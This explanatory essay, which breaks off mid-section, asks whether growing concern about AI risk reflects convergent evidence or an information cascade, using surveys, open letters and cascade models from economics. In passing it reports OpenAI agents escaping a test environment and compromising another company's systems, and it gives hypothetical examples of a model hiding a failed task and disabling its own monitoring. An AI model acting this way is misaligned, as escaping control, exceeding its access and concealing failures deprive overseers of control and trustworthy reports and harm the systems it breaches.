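# Is rising concern about AI risk an information cascade or the result of convergent evidence?

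## The rise of concern about AI risk and three ways to explain it

In its strongest form, concern about AI risk is the fear that people will lose control of advanced artificial intelligence, or that such AI will kill everyone. Losing control would mean that AI systems pursue aims their developers never intended and are too capable for anyone to correct or shut down. This could lead to human extinction, or to a world in which humans survive but no longer decide anything important. Surveys often combine both outcomes in one question. For example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reused the wording of a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asks for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

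Concern about AI risk was fringe in 2014. By late 2026, many AI researchers, the heads of several leading AI companies and much of the American public shared it to some degree. An outsider who cannot judge the technical arguments might treat that agreement as evidence in itself, but its strength as evidence depends on how the agreement arose.

### From 2014 to 2026

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that an AI far more capable than humans would be hard to control. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning that year with the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* recounts. According to *Diary of a Doomer*, a first-hand account of twelve years of arguing about the subject, AI researchers often dismissed Bostrom's book as "philosophy". The subject reached a mass audience in 2023, soon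 after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the danger, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which expressed concern about catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the declaration as part of a move from expert alarm to state policy.

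Concern rose unevenly. As late as March 2026, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) took public silence about AI risk as its starting point. In July, after OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing development. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with a warning that drew over 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, then said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). By November, more than half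 of the AI researchers questioned in one survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026).

### Four populations

Claims that "experts" or "people" are growing more worried often run together four populations with different knowledge and different motives.

The 1,321 AI researchers who answered the question that Kauk reused gave a median probability of 5%, but the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%, so there was no settled view. The results also depend on the question. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a University College London team put an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", to over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries, and that existential threat was not their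 main concern. Both findings can be right, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about something more likely and more immediate.

Staff and leaders of AI companies see systems before anyone else does, and they also make money from them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* notes that the people with the clearest view of progress have the strongest incentives to keep going. Many company staff are also researchers, so the two groups overlap, but where researchers work seems to matter. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*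 (2026) and found that those in universities were more sceptical of explosive AI progress than those in the companies.

Superforecasters are people whose probability estimates on a wide range of subjects have proved the most accurate. They put the probability of AI catastrophe at roughly a tenth of what specialists in the field estimate.

Pollsters mostly ask the general public about worry rather than probability, and the answers to the two kinds of question differ widely. In September 2026, 73% of Americans said they were concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In a poll of registered voters a few months earlier, 27% called extinction from AI likely, and only 6% named AI among their top two issues (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

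### Three explanations

Growing agreement might rest on different observations, made by different people, that support the same conclusion. Suppose an engineer at one company watches a model conceal a failed task, while a researcher at another finds that training does not remove an unwanted goal from a different model, and neither has heard of the other's result. If both become worried, their worry is convergent evidence because each contributes an observation that the other lacked.

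The concern might instead rest on shared evidence, meaning that many people have examined the same material and judged it independently. When OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in 2026, many people formed an opinion from the same few disclosures. They may all have reasoned well, but if the disclosures were misleading, they were all misled.

Another possible explanation is copying, where people hold or voice a view because others do, out of deference, social pressure or a sensible guess that the others know more. What people learn from watching others act or speak is called social information, and economists have shown that relying on it can be rational. In an information cascade, it is rational for each person in turn to act like the others, whatever their own evidence suggests. Lichtenberg raised this possibility about Coxon's post, noting that several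 more senior people had said much the same since 2023 without any comparable response. A run of identical actions is called a herd whatever caused it, and a cascade is one possible cause.

The three explanations overlap in practice. For example, a programmer who hears Hinton's warning, reads the arguments behind it, and tries but fails to refute them has partly followed Hinton and partly tested the arguments independently.

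### Why five witnesses can count as one

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a claim. It is the probability of making the observation if the claim is true, divided by the probability of making it if the claim is false. The new odds on the claim are the old odds multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose a judge, before hearing any witness, thinks there is a 10% chance that a driver ran a red light, or odds of 1 to 9. Ana, a bystander, says the light was red. The probability that she would say this is 0.8 if the light was red and 0.2 if it was not, so her report has a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

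Now four more bystanders say the same. If each watched from a different corner, is as reliable as Ana and spoke to nobody, the five reports are conditionally independent, which means that, given the actual colour of the light, one person's report doesn't change the probability of another's. The reports still tend to match because everyone was looking at the same light, but one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The ratios then multiply, 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024, and the probability rises to 99%. If the four others saw nothing and are repeating Ana, they would have said "red" once she had said it, whatever the colour was. Their reports then each have a ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 31%.

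The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out the general rule in a paper on how a layperson should choose between experts. For a claim H and two believers, A and B,

combined ratio = P(A believes H | H) / P(A believes H | not H) × P(B believes H | A does, and H) / P(B believes H | A does, and not H).

B's agreement adds evidence only through the last fraction. *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (Goldman, 2001) showed that this fraction can equal 1 even if B doesn't always agree with A. B might agree only 80% or 40% of the time, but if B is just as likely to agree when A is wrong as when A is right, B's agreement adds nothing. It adds something only if B had some chance of catching A's error, either by looking independently or by testing A's reasons.

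Two intermediate cases are closer to how people really form opinions. In the first, each of the four others privately tosses a coin, repeats Ana's report on heads, and honestly reports their own observation on tails. If Ana says "red", each of them also says "red" with probability 0.9 if she is right and 0.6 if she is wrong. That gives a ratio of 1.5 for each of them and about 20 for all five reports together. In the second, all five, including Ana, watch the same blurred recording. The recording is right with probability 0.8, and each viewer reads it correctly nine times in ten. One viewer's report has a ratio of about 2.8. Five matching reports make a misreading very unlikely and raise the ratio to about 4, but adding viewers cannot raise it further because they cannot correct a fault in the recording.

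| How the five came to agree | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Four repeat Ana | 4 | 31% |
| All five watch one recording | about 4 | 31% |
| Four repeat Ana or report their own observation, by coin toss | about 20 | 69% |
| All five watch the light from different corners | 1,024 | 99% |

Coady disputed Goldman's conclusion in *When experts disagree*, arguing that the principle behind it is not true in general and that the formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. The number of followers can count as evidence at least when people are choosy about whom they follow. A large following is then some sign that the leader is reliable, even if no follower has observed anything. Goldman's formula allows for this, since choosy followers are more likely to follow a leader who is right. Copying alone is therefore not enough reason to ignore a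 crowd. One also needs to know how the crowd picked its leader.

Barnett argues in *Philosophical Studies* that if an observer could have predicted with certainty that two or twenty thinkers would agree, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than the belief of one of them. Applying this test doesn't require knowing who talked to whom. Kauk's experiment is an extreme case. Kauk asked 241 language models the extinction question and got a median answer of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human researchers. Kauk does not regard the answers as independent judgments, because the models are probably repeating their training data, including published expert polls. Adding their answers to those of the human researchers would largely count the same human opinions again.

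### Mixtures, and what copying does not show

Actual concern about AI is probably a mixture of information cascade and convergent evidence, closer to the example of the coin-tossing bystanders than to either extreme, and the proportions may well differ between the four populations. Company staff have the best access to separate evidence because they work with different unreleased systems, but they also work side by side, read the same incident reports and watch their colleagues resign. The forecasters' much lower estimates suggest that whatever raised the specialists' concern did not have the same effect on everyone who could read the same published papers.

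The evidence about researchers is harder to interpret. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as their own survival. Agreeing with a concern without knowing the arguments for it looks like copying, but researchers could also have become worried through their own work without learning the safety field's vocabulary. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the field's ideas, which would be unexpected if concern were spreading mainly among people who didn't know the reasons for it.

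Few people have private evidence about advanced AI, so shared evidence and copying should account for most of the public's concern. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) presented one September poll as following warnings from industry figures. But people responded differently to the same news. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals between 2023 and 2026, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Differences in whom people trust seem a likelier cause of that gap than differences in the information available to them.

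Learning that many people are worried should shift an outsider's beliefs by very different amounts depending on why those people are worried. The 1,100 signatures on the July letter could reflect hundreds of partly separate observations, one incident that everybody read about, or the judgment of a few respected colleagues.

None of these explanations settles whether the worry is justified. In the economists' models, a cascade can settle on the correct answer. Lichtenberg makes the same point about Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's looser "availability cascade", in which repetition makes a claim seem plausible, noting that it can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. In Goldman's analysis, blind followers are exactly as reliable as their leader. A judge who discovers that four bystanders were repeating Ana should lower the estimate from 99% to 31%, not to the original 10%, because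 Ana's own report is still evidence. Unconcern can also spread by copying. If researchers in 2014 dismissed Bostrom's book because their colleagues did, their agreement should be discounted in the same way.

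## How an information cascade forms

Unlike the bystanders who repeated Ana, people in an information cascade have evidence of their own. In three papers, economists explained why people would still set that evidence aside. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, developed the idea independently. Welch (1992), in *Sequential Sales, Learning, and Cascades*, applied it to companies selling shares to the public for the first time. Later investors can see whether earlier ones bought, so they imitate them and ignore their own information, and the offering quickly succeeds or fails.

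Banerjee's opening example is a choice between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people arrive one after another, all believing at first that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person can infer that tip from the choice. It cancels her own tip for B, which leaves her with the original 51%, so she goes to A too. She would have gone there whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem she did. All hundred end up at A, although the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after. Banerjee called the harm that each imitator does to later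 arrivals the "herd externality".

Banerjee's formal model is more complicated than the restaurant story because people search a continuous range of options for the single right one, and some of them have no information. The model by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch has only two options, so it more closely resembles the decision whether to endorse a claim.

### The simple binary model

Suppose an organiser asks a line of researchers, one at a time, to sign a letter saying that a new AI system is dangerous. Everyone starts out thinking the system is equally likely to be dangerous or not. Each researcher has privately run one test on it, which gives the right answer with probability p, more than one half but less than 1, independently of the other tests. Researchers can see who signed and who declined before them, but not each other's test results. Each researcher's only aim is to sign if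 the system is dangerous and decline if it isn't, and anyone who finds the two equally likely tosses a coin.

Bob goes first. He has only his own test, so he signs if the result was alarming and declines if it was reassuring.

Carol can infer Bob's result from his decision. If he signed and her result was also alarming, she signs. If he signed but her result was reassuring, the two results cancel and she tosses a coin.

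Dan sees that Bob and Carol both signed. Bob's result was certainly alarming, and Carol's probably was, because she would certainly have signed after an alarming result but only half the time after a reassuring one. Together, their results outweigh a single reassuring test, so Dan signs whatever his own test showed. He is now in a cascade. Eve, who comes next, knows that Dan would have signed either way, so she learns nothing from his signature. She is in the same position he was, so she also signs whatever her own test showed, as does everyone after her.

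If Bob signs but Carol declines, her result must have been reassuring, so it cancels his, and Dan decides as if he were first in line. Any number of such pairs can cancel, so the next person needs to consider only the lead, meaning the number of signatures minus the number of refusals. With no lead, researchers follow their own tests. With a lead of one signature, they sign if their test was alarming and toss a coin if it was reassuring. A lead of two signatures or two refusals starts a cascade in that direction.

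The chance that the cascade is the correct one follows from the first two decisions. Take p = 0.7 and suppose the system really is dangerous. Bob signs with probability 0.7. If he does, Carol signs with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85, so both sign with probability 0.595. By the same reasoning both decline with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. In the remaining 21% of cases they split and the next pair starts again under the same odds. The correct cascade therefore wins with probability 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%. For any p,

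P(correct cascade) = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

Cascades also start early. At p = 0.7, the chance that no cascade has started after ten people is 0.21⁵, or about 0.04%. Even when the tests are barely better than coin tosses, the chance is below 0.1%.

| Accuracy of one test (p) | Probability of a correct cascade | Likelihood ratio of a run of two or more signatures | Likelihood ratio of five independent signatures |
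|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.513 | 1.05 | 1.22 |
| 0.6 | 0.632 | 1.71 | 7.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.753 | 3.05 | 69 |

At p = 0.7, a researcher who ignored everyone else would be right 70% of the time, while one who could see a thousand earlier decisions would be right only about 75% of the time. Together, the thousand tests contained enough information to settle the question, but almost none of it reached later researchers.

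### If the tests were visible

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of thirty years of this research, compares the standard case with one in which everyone can see earlier people's private signals as well as their actions. In the example, each researcher would post the test result beside the decision. Suppose Bob and Carol both post alarming results and Dan's is reassuring. Dan still signs, since the count is two to one, but his result is now on the record, and if Eve's is reassuring too, the count is tied. New results keep being added whatever people decide. After a hundred posted results at p = 0.7, the majority result would be correct more than 99.9% of the time.

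Whether the tests are visible or hidden, everyone eventually acts alike. With visible tests this happens because the accumulated evidence has become overwhelming, and with hidden tests because two early decisions happened to match. Someone looking at a long list of signatures could not tell which had happened without knowing what the signers knew about one another's reasons.

People can rationally join a cascade even when they know they are in one. Baltag, Christoff and colleagues (2013) examined this in *Logical Models of Informational Cascades*, using an example from laboratory experiments. An urn holds either two white balls and one black or two black and one white. People go in one at a time, draw a ball, put it back, and write their guess about the urn on a blackboard. Baltag and colleagues assume that anyone facing a tie goes with their own ball. If the first two people guess "white",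 a third who draws black should still put the probability of the white urn at two thirds, and so should also write "white". Using a formal logic of belief, Baltag and colleagues proved that this still happens when everybody reasons perfectly about everybody else and knows that cascades are possible. Dan may therefore understand that the signatures after Carol's will add no evidence, and still do better by adding his own. Similarly, knowing the economics of cascades does not by itself make AI researchers less likely to join one.

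### What a run of endorsements is worth

An outsider who sees the signatures can weigh them one at a time with likelihood ratios. At p = 0.7, Bob's signature has a ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, because he signs exactly when his test is alarming. Carol's is weaker evidence because she might have tossed a coin. Given that Bob signed, she signs with probability 0.85 if the system is dangerous and 0.65 if it isn't, so her signature has a ratio of 0.85/0.65, or about 1.31. In general, her ratio is (1 + p)/(2 − p). Dan signs with probability 1 in either case, so his signature and every later one have a ratio of 1.

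The ratios multiply to about 3.05, and the combined ratio is the same for a run of a hundred signatures as for two. Five signatures from researchers who hadn't seen one another's decisions would have a combined ratio of about 69. An outsider who began at 10%, like the judge in the traffic case, should go to about 25% after the run of a hundred and to about 88% after the five independent signatures.

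Even the second signature may not reflect an alarming test. In about 27% of runs that begin with two signatures at p = 0.7, Carol's own test was reassuring and she signed because of a coin toss. The figure of 3.05 depends on that coin toss. If Carol always followed her own test when she was torn, as people do in the urn example, two matching signatures would be worth 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4. In their review, Bikhchandani and colleagues make a related point about overconfidence. Someone who slightly overrates their own evidence will act on it when a modest person would toss a coin, and everyone further back gains from that.

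When evidence is costly to gather, by contrast, a run can rest on less of it. In a variant that the review describes, nobody starts with a test result, and running the test costs something. Bob pays for the test if the cost is low enough. Carol doesn't, however low the cost, because no single result could give her a better choice than copying Bob, and neither does anyone after her. The whole run then rests on one test and is worth 2.33. This variant may suit AI risk better than the original, since learning enough to judge the technical arguments can take months, while reading a list of names takes a minute. With any of these changes, the length of the run still doesn't matter once the cascade has begun.

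People in a cascade act alike but don't all believe the same thing. If Dan's test was alarming, he thinks after seeing two signatures that there is an 88% chance the system is dangerous. If it was reassuring, he puts the chance at 57%. He signs either way. Suppose a pollster confidentially asks a hundred researchers in the cascade for their probabilities. If the system is dangerous, about seventy will answer 88% and thirty will answer 57%. If it is safe, the proportions will be roughly reversed. The pollster could therefore be nearly certain from these answers whether the system is dangerous, but could learn almost nothing about it from the signatures. Real researchers' probabilities vary for many reasons besides private evidence, so an actual survey would be harder to interpret. Still, this is a strong reason to ask people for probabilities instead of counting signatures.

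### Who goes first

If four researchers each have a test result, two alarming and two reassuring, whether they sign can depend on who decides first. If the two with alarming results go first, both sign and a cascade of signing begins. If the two with reassuring results go first, nobody signs, even though the evidence is the same. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of events as well as on the events themselves. Two groups of researchers with equally good evidence about AI could therefore settle on opposite views because different people happened to speak first, and each group would keep its view until something from outside disturbed it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch warned that "it can be futile to seek grand causal forces" behind a social change when chance early events decide the outcome.

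The effect is stronger if the first mover is known to have even slightly better information. Suppose Bob's test is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70%. Bob's result outweighs Carol's whenever they conflict, so she has no tie to break and follows him whatever her own test shows. Everybody else does the same. The entire run then carries only the information in Bob's test, a likelihood ratio of 0.71/0.29, or about 2.45. Bikhchandani and colleagues call someone in Bob's position a fashion leader.

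If Bob's test is instead right 69% of the time, slightly less often than the others', Carol trusts her own result when it conflicts with his. When both sign, their signatures therefore reflect two alarming tests, with a combined likelihood ratio of about 5.2. Lowering Bob's accuracy by two percentage points has more than doubled the evidence in the run. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch proved more generally that everyone from the third person on is better off if the first is slightly less accurate than the rest than if the first is slightly more accurate. But a much better informed leader can help the followers. At p = 0.7, they do better with a leader than without one as long as the leader is right more than about 75% of the time.

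Some institutions seem to have understood the problem and had members vote in reverse order of seniority. The 2021 review notes that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, did this, and that US Navy courts use a similar order. By contrast, the list of signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter that AI company employees signed in July 2026, began with the chief scientists of Thinking Machines, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a copy that a GitHub user saved on the day of publication (akrolsmir, 2026). The names may not be in the order in which people signed, but an engineer deciding whether to sign would have seen the most senior names first.

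Such names may not be decisive in practice. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch thought it often unrealistic that one person would determine everything, and suggested instead that early and well-informed people have disproportionate influence. An engineer who has spent a year watching an unreleased model misbehave may think that evidence is better than a chief scientist's, and in the cascade model someone who thinks so has no reason to defer.

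### Do letters and surveys fit the model?

The 3.05 figure holds only under the model's assumptions that people act in sequence, can choose only coarse actions, cannot see each other's reasons and all have the same stakes. Signing a letter about AI risk and answering a survey fit these assumptions to different degrees.

For a cascade to form, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch required only that enough people act after seeing what others did, not that everyone act in strict order. A public letter that collects names over weeks meets that condition. *Pacing the Frontier* meets it less well than it appears to. akrolsmir's copy already had 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported a total of more than 1,200 a day later. Most of the signatories must have decided to sign before publication or within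 hours of it, when they had little or no public list to follow. They could still have followed colleagues, since 533 of the names came from Anthropic alone and people who share an office hear who is signing.

Letters also differ from the model because they show only one of the two actions. Dan could see refusals as well as signatures, but nobody knows how many AI company employees read *Pacing the Frontier* and decided not to sign. *Aggregate information cascades* (Guarino, Harmgart and Huck, 2011) studied this situation, assuming that people see only the total number of endorsements and don't know their own place in line. It found that a cascade can form on the visible action but not on the invisible one. According to the 2021 review, this changes if people have some idea of how late in line they are. Someone who comes across a month-old letter with six names can infer that many others declined,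 so a cascade of not signing is also possible.

Survey respondents normally answer without seeing one another's answers, so no cascade can form within a single survey. But they may well have read last year's survey or the latest letter, so their answers may reflect a cascade that began elsewhere.

**Coarse actions.** A person can only sign a statement or not sign it. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* says only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". A researcher who puts that risk at 2% and one who puts it at 60% could both sign, and their signatures wouldn't show the difference. The text of *Pacing the Frontier*, which the blogger thezvi quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, doesn't call for a slowdown now, so even people who don't currently want one could support it. Polls that offer "concerned" or "not concerned" are almost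 as coarse as letters. A survey that asks for a probability shows small differences in belief, and cascades in the strict sense cannot form where every change in belief changes the action.

**Hidden reasons.** Letters best fit the assumption that people's reasons are hidden. Of the 1,134 people on the first-day list, 70 (about one in sixteen) left a public comment, and 267 were anonymous. The preamble to the 2023 statement says that it is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously, which it does by publishing their names without their reasons. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* says that the organisers verified signatories by email or personal contact. This shows that the names were genuine, but not whether the signatories had evidence of their own.

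Researchers also explain their views in papers, talks and interviews, so the real world is somewhat closer to the case with visible tests. But partial openness may not be enough to prevent wrong cascades. The 2021 review describes a version of the model in which each person also learns the private signal of whoever acted immediately before, and wrong cascades still form, some of which last forever. Evidence about unreleased models is probably the hardest to pass on, and it is what outsiders most need from company staff.

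Surveys also usually don't show respondents' reasons. The question that Kauk reused required only a number from researchers, with no argument. Field's questions about what experts knew of the safety literature are a partial exception, since they give some idea of what the experts based their answers on.

In the model, everyone gains the same from being right, and nobody gains anything from agreeing. Neither assumption holds for an open letter. An employee who signs may risk displeasing a manager, but a founder doesn't. A letter with a thousand names is safer to join and more likely to work than one with ten, so people have a reason to follow the crowd that has nothing to do with evidence. An anonymous survey removes most of that pressure, but it gives people little reason to think hard about their answers.

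The model treats signing a false alarm as exactly as bad as ignoring a true one, which is why researchers sign once they think danger is more likely than not. With extinction at stake, many people would sign at a far lower probability. Suppose everyone starts at 10%, would sign at anything above 5%, and has a test that is right 70% of the time. An alarming result raises Bob's estimate to 21%, so he signs, but a reassuring one would have lowered it to 4.5% and he would have declined. Carol can therefore infer from his signature that his test was alarming. If her own test is reassuring, the two results cancel out and she is back at 10%, so she signs whatever her result. Everyone after her signs for the same reason. One signature is enough to start this cascade, and the whole run of signatures provides only as much evidence as Bob's test, a likelihood ratio of 2.33.

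If the same people would sign only when their estimate was above 50%, nobody would ever sign. An alarming test raises each person's estimate only to 21%, and because they all decline whatever their results, others learn nothing from their refusals. Researchers in 2014 may have been in a similar position, each with a private reason for worry that was too weak to act on alone and that no one else could see.

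## Other processes that produce the same agreement

When one of the assumptions behind the cascade model fails, people may still all sign the same letter, but their signatures can be far stronger or far weaker evidence than those in a cascade.

### When private evidence varies in strength

In the binary model, every researcher's test was equally reliable, so after two signatures nobody had a result strong enough to justify refusing to sign. Real evidence varies in strength. One engineer may feel only vaguely uneasy about an AI model, while another has read logs of it disabling its own monitoring.

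Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, studied what happens when people's evidence differs in this way. The outcome depends on whether there is a limit to how strong one person's evidence can be. Without a limit, no cascade ever starts, because the next person could always get evidence strong enough to make them act differently from the people before them. Everyone still ends up taking the same action, and it is the correct one.

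Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example of evidence with no limit on its strength. Suppose each researcher's test produces a score s between 0 and 1, with probability density 2s if the system is dangerous and 2 − 2s if it is safe. A score has a likelihood ratio of s/(1 − s), which is 1 at 0.5 and 99 at 0.99. Starting from even odds, Bob signs if his score is above 0.5. That happens with probability 3/4 if the system is dangerous and 1/4 if it is safe, so his signature has a ratio of 3. Carol takes Bob's signature into account and signs unless her score is below 0.25. Her signature raises the combined ratio to 5. Dan signs unless his score is below 1/6, and his signature raises it to 7. Each further signature adds 2, so n signatures in a row have a combined ratio of 2n + 1.

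| Strength of each person's evidence | One signature | Run of five | Run of a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests equally reliable (70%) | 2.33 | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| Varied, with no ratio above 3 | 1.67 | 2.8 | just under 3 |
| Varied, with no upper limit | 3 | 11 | 201 |

The middle row uses another of their examples, in which the densities are 1/2 + s and 3/2 − s. Every signature reveals a little about the signer's evidence, but each reveals so much less than the one before that the total never reaches 3. Economists call this a limit cascade. It can settle on the wrong answer, and one modest public signal can break it, as in a true cascade.

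An outsider would want to know which row applies, since a hundred signatures are worth 3 in one case and 201 in the other. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that no data could settle this directly, because extremely strong evidence that almost never turns up looks the same as evidence that doesn't exist.

Refusals are more informative. Suppose a hundred people have signed under the conditions of the bottom row, so that an outsider who began at 50% is now 99.5% sure that the system is dangerous. If the next person publicly declines, the outsider's estimate falls to about 33%, because the outsider can infer that only someone with an extremely reassuring test result would have declined. In the binary model, nobody in a cascade of signing ever declines, whatever their test shows. A well-informed dissenter who stops a long run of signatures and changes other people's minds is therefore more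 likely in a herd without a cascade.

In *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, Rich and Liu (2024) note that many people, in experiments and in ordinary life, stick to their own evidence when, under the standard model, they should follow the crowd. They compare this with cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by being selfish but all do better if all cooperate. The dissenter gives up some accuracy, but everyone who comes later gains a new piece of evidence. A few stubborn people can break up a cascade without having stronger evidence than anyone else.

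Differences in values can also make it harder to learn from other people's choices. Smith and Sørensen found that when people want different things, learning can stall while people keep splitting between two actions, which they call confounded learning. Suppose some researchers would sign a warning at a 2% chance of catastrophe and others only at 40%. An observer who doesn't know each researcher's threshold can't tell whether a refusal reflects reassuring evidence or a high threshold. Observers may then learn nothing more even from a long record of signatures and refusals, although each researcher is still using private evidence.

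### Signatures and stated probabilities

If the researchers announced probabilities instead of signing or declining, their evidence would not get lost. If each test is right 70% of the time, Bob announces 70% after an alarming result. Dan can then work out Carol's result from her figure, which is 50% if her test was reassuring and 84% if it was alarming. The same works for everyone after them, so the latest figure always reflects all the evidence so far.

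According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, In Ho Lee showed in 1993 that wrong cascades are always possible when people must choose from a list of separate options. In a 2018 paper, Ali gave the rule that cascades cannot form when every change in a person's belief changes their action. Stating an unrounded probability meets that condition if the person is trying to be accurate.

Adding a few more options isn't always enough. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider people who choose a number between 0 and 1. The truth is either 0 or 1, and the penalty is the square of the distance from it. If Bob can choose only 0 or 1, he follows his test and expects a penalty of 0.3. If he can also choose 1/2, he chooses it whatever his test shows, because the expected penalty is only 0.25. Others then learn nothing about his test from his choice, and everyone after him chooses 1/2 too. Going from three options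 to five reduces the group's eventual error considerably. But when the tests are right only 51% of the time, a scale with 49 options does no better than one with three, because one test changes people's estimates too little to move them to the next point on the scale.

A poll with a neutral middle answer may therefore hide more than a poll that forces a choice. Rounding probabilities has a similar effect, because a researcher whose private evidence raises her estimate from 10% to 12% may well still say 10%.

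People also need a reason to be precise. In Banerjee's model, cascades occur even though the options form a continuous range, because a near miss brings no reward. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that a continuous scale can behave like a coarse one if all choices within part of it bring the same reward. Someone who states a probability of extinction gains nothing from saying 13% instead of 10%, and may repeat a figure from Amodei or a published survey. A stated probability is still more informative than a signature, but only to the extent that the speaker worked it out.

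### Counting the same evidence many times

The cascade model also assumes that Eve recognises that Dan's signature is worthless as evidence. Eyster and Rabin (2010) doubted that people are so careful. In their model, people treat each other person's action as if it reflected only that person's private evidence, forgetting that the others were watching one another too. If a hundred diners in turn choose the same restaurant, a naive observer counts a hundred tips in its favour, although a careful one would infer at most two.

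The mistake compounds as more researchers make it. Suppose researchers announce their probabilities in turn, and the first two, Bob and Carol, get alarming results while everyone after them gets reassuring ones. Careful researchers would soon become less worried. Naive ones count Bob's result once when they hear from Bob and again when they hear from Carol, who had already taken it into account. The fourth person counts Bob's result four times, the fifth eight times and the tenth 256 times.

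| Person | Own test | Probability if everyone is careful | Probability if everyone is naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Alarming | 70% | 70% |
| Carol | Alarming | 84% | 84% |
| Dan | Reassuring | 70% | 84% |
| Eve | Reassuring | 50% | 97% |
| Frank | Reassuring | 30% | 99.9% |

By Frank's turn, three of the five tests are reassuring, yet he is almost certain of danger. Finely graded actions prevent cascades among careful people, but they do not prevent this overconfidence. In Eyster and Rabin's main simulated example, naive people became fully confident of something false 11% of the time, although both their evidence and their actions varied continuously. Careful people in the same setting always learn the truth eventually.

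Eyster and Rabin also considered three people who take turns forever, each getting fresh evidence in every round. Any of them would learn the truth by working alone, but naive people who watch one another can settle on the wrong answer, so on average they would be better off in isolation. A small community of AI safety researchers who constantly read one another's forecasts might face this problem even if every member kept running new experiments.

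The clearest difference between this process and a cascade is confidence. If careful people settle on the wrong answer 40% of the time, their average confidence cannot exceed 60%, so a rational cascade cannot produce frequent, near-certain error. Checking for such error requires many questions with known answers, and no such record exists for human extinction.

Eyster and Rabin acknowledged that complete naivety is an extreme assumption and that their model would get some things badly wrong. But complete sophistication is hardly more believable, since, as Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) argue, it seems unrealistic to expect people to discount fully for repetition when they see all their neighbours make the same choice. People probably fall somewhere in between, which would make a run of warnings from prominent figures more persuasive than it should be and harder to reverse than a cascade.

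### Agreeing in order to look competent

People may also follow others because they care what an audience thinks of them. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) argued that managers sometimes ignore their own information and copy other managers' investments to protect their reputations. This is bad for society but can be rational for the managers.

In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Able managers have useful information and the others have only noise, but neither manager knows which type they are. Employers judge each manager's ability from both the manager's decision and how the investment turned out.

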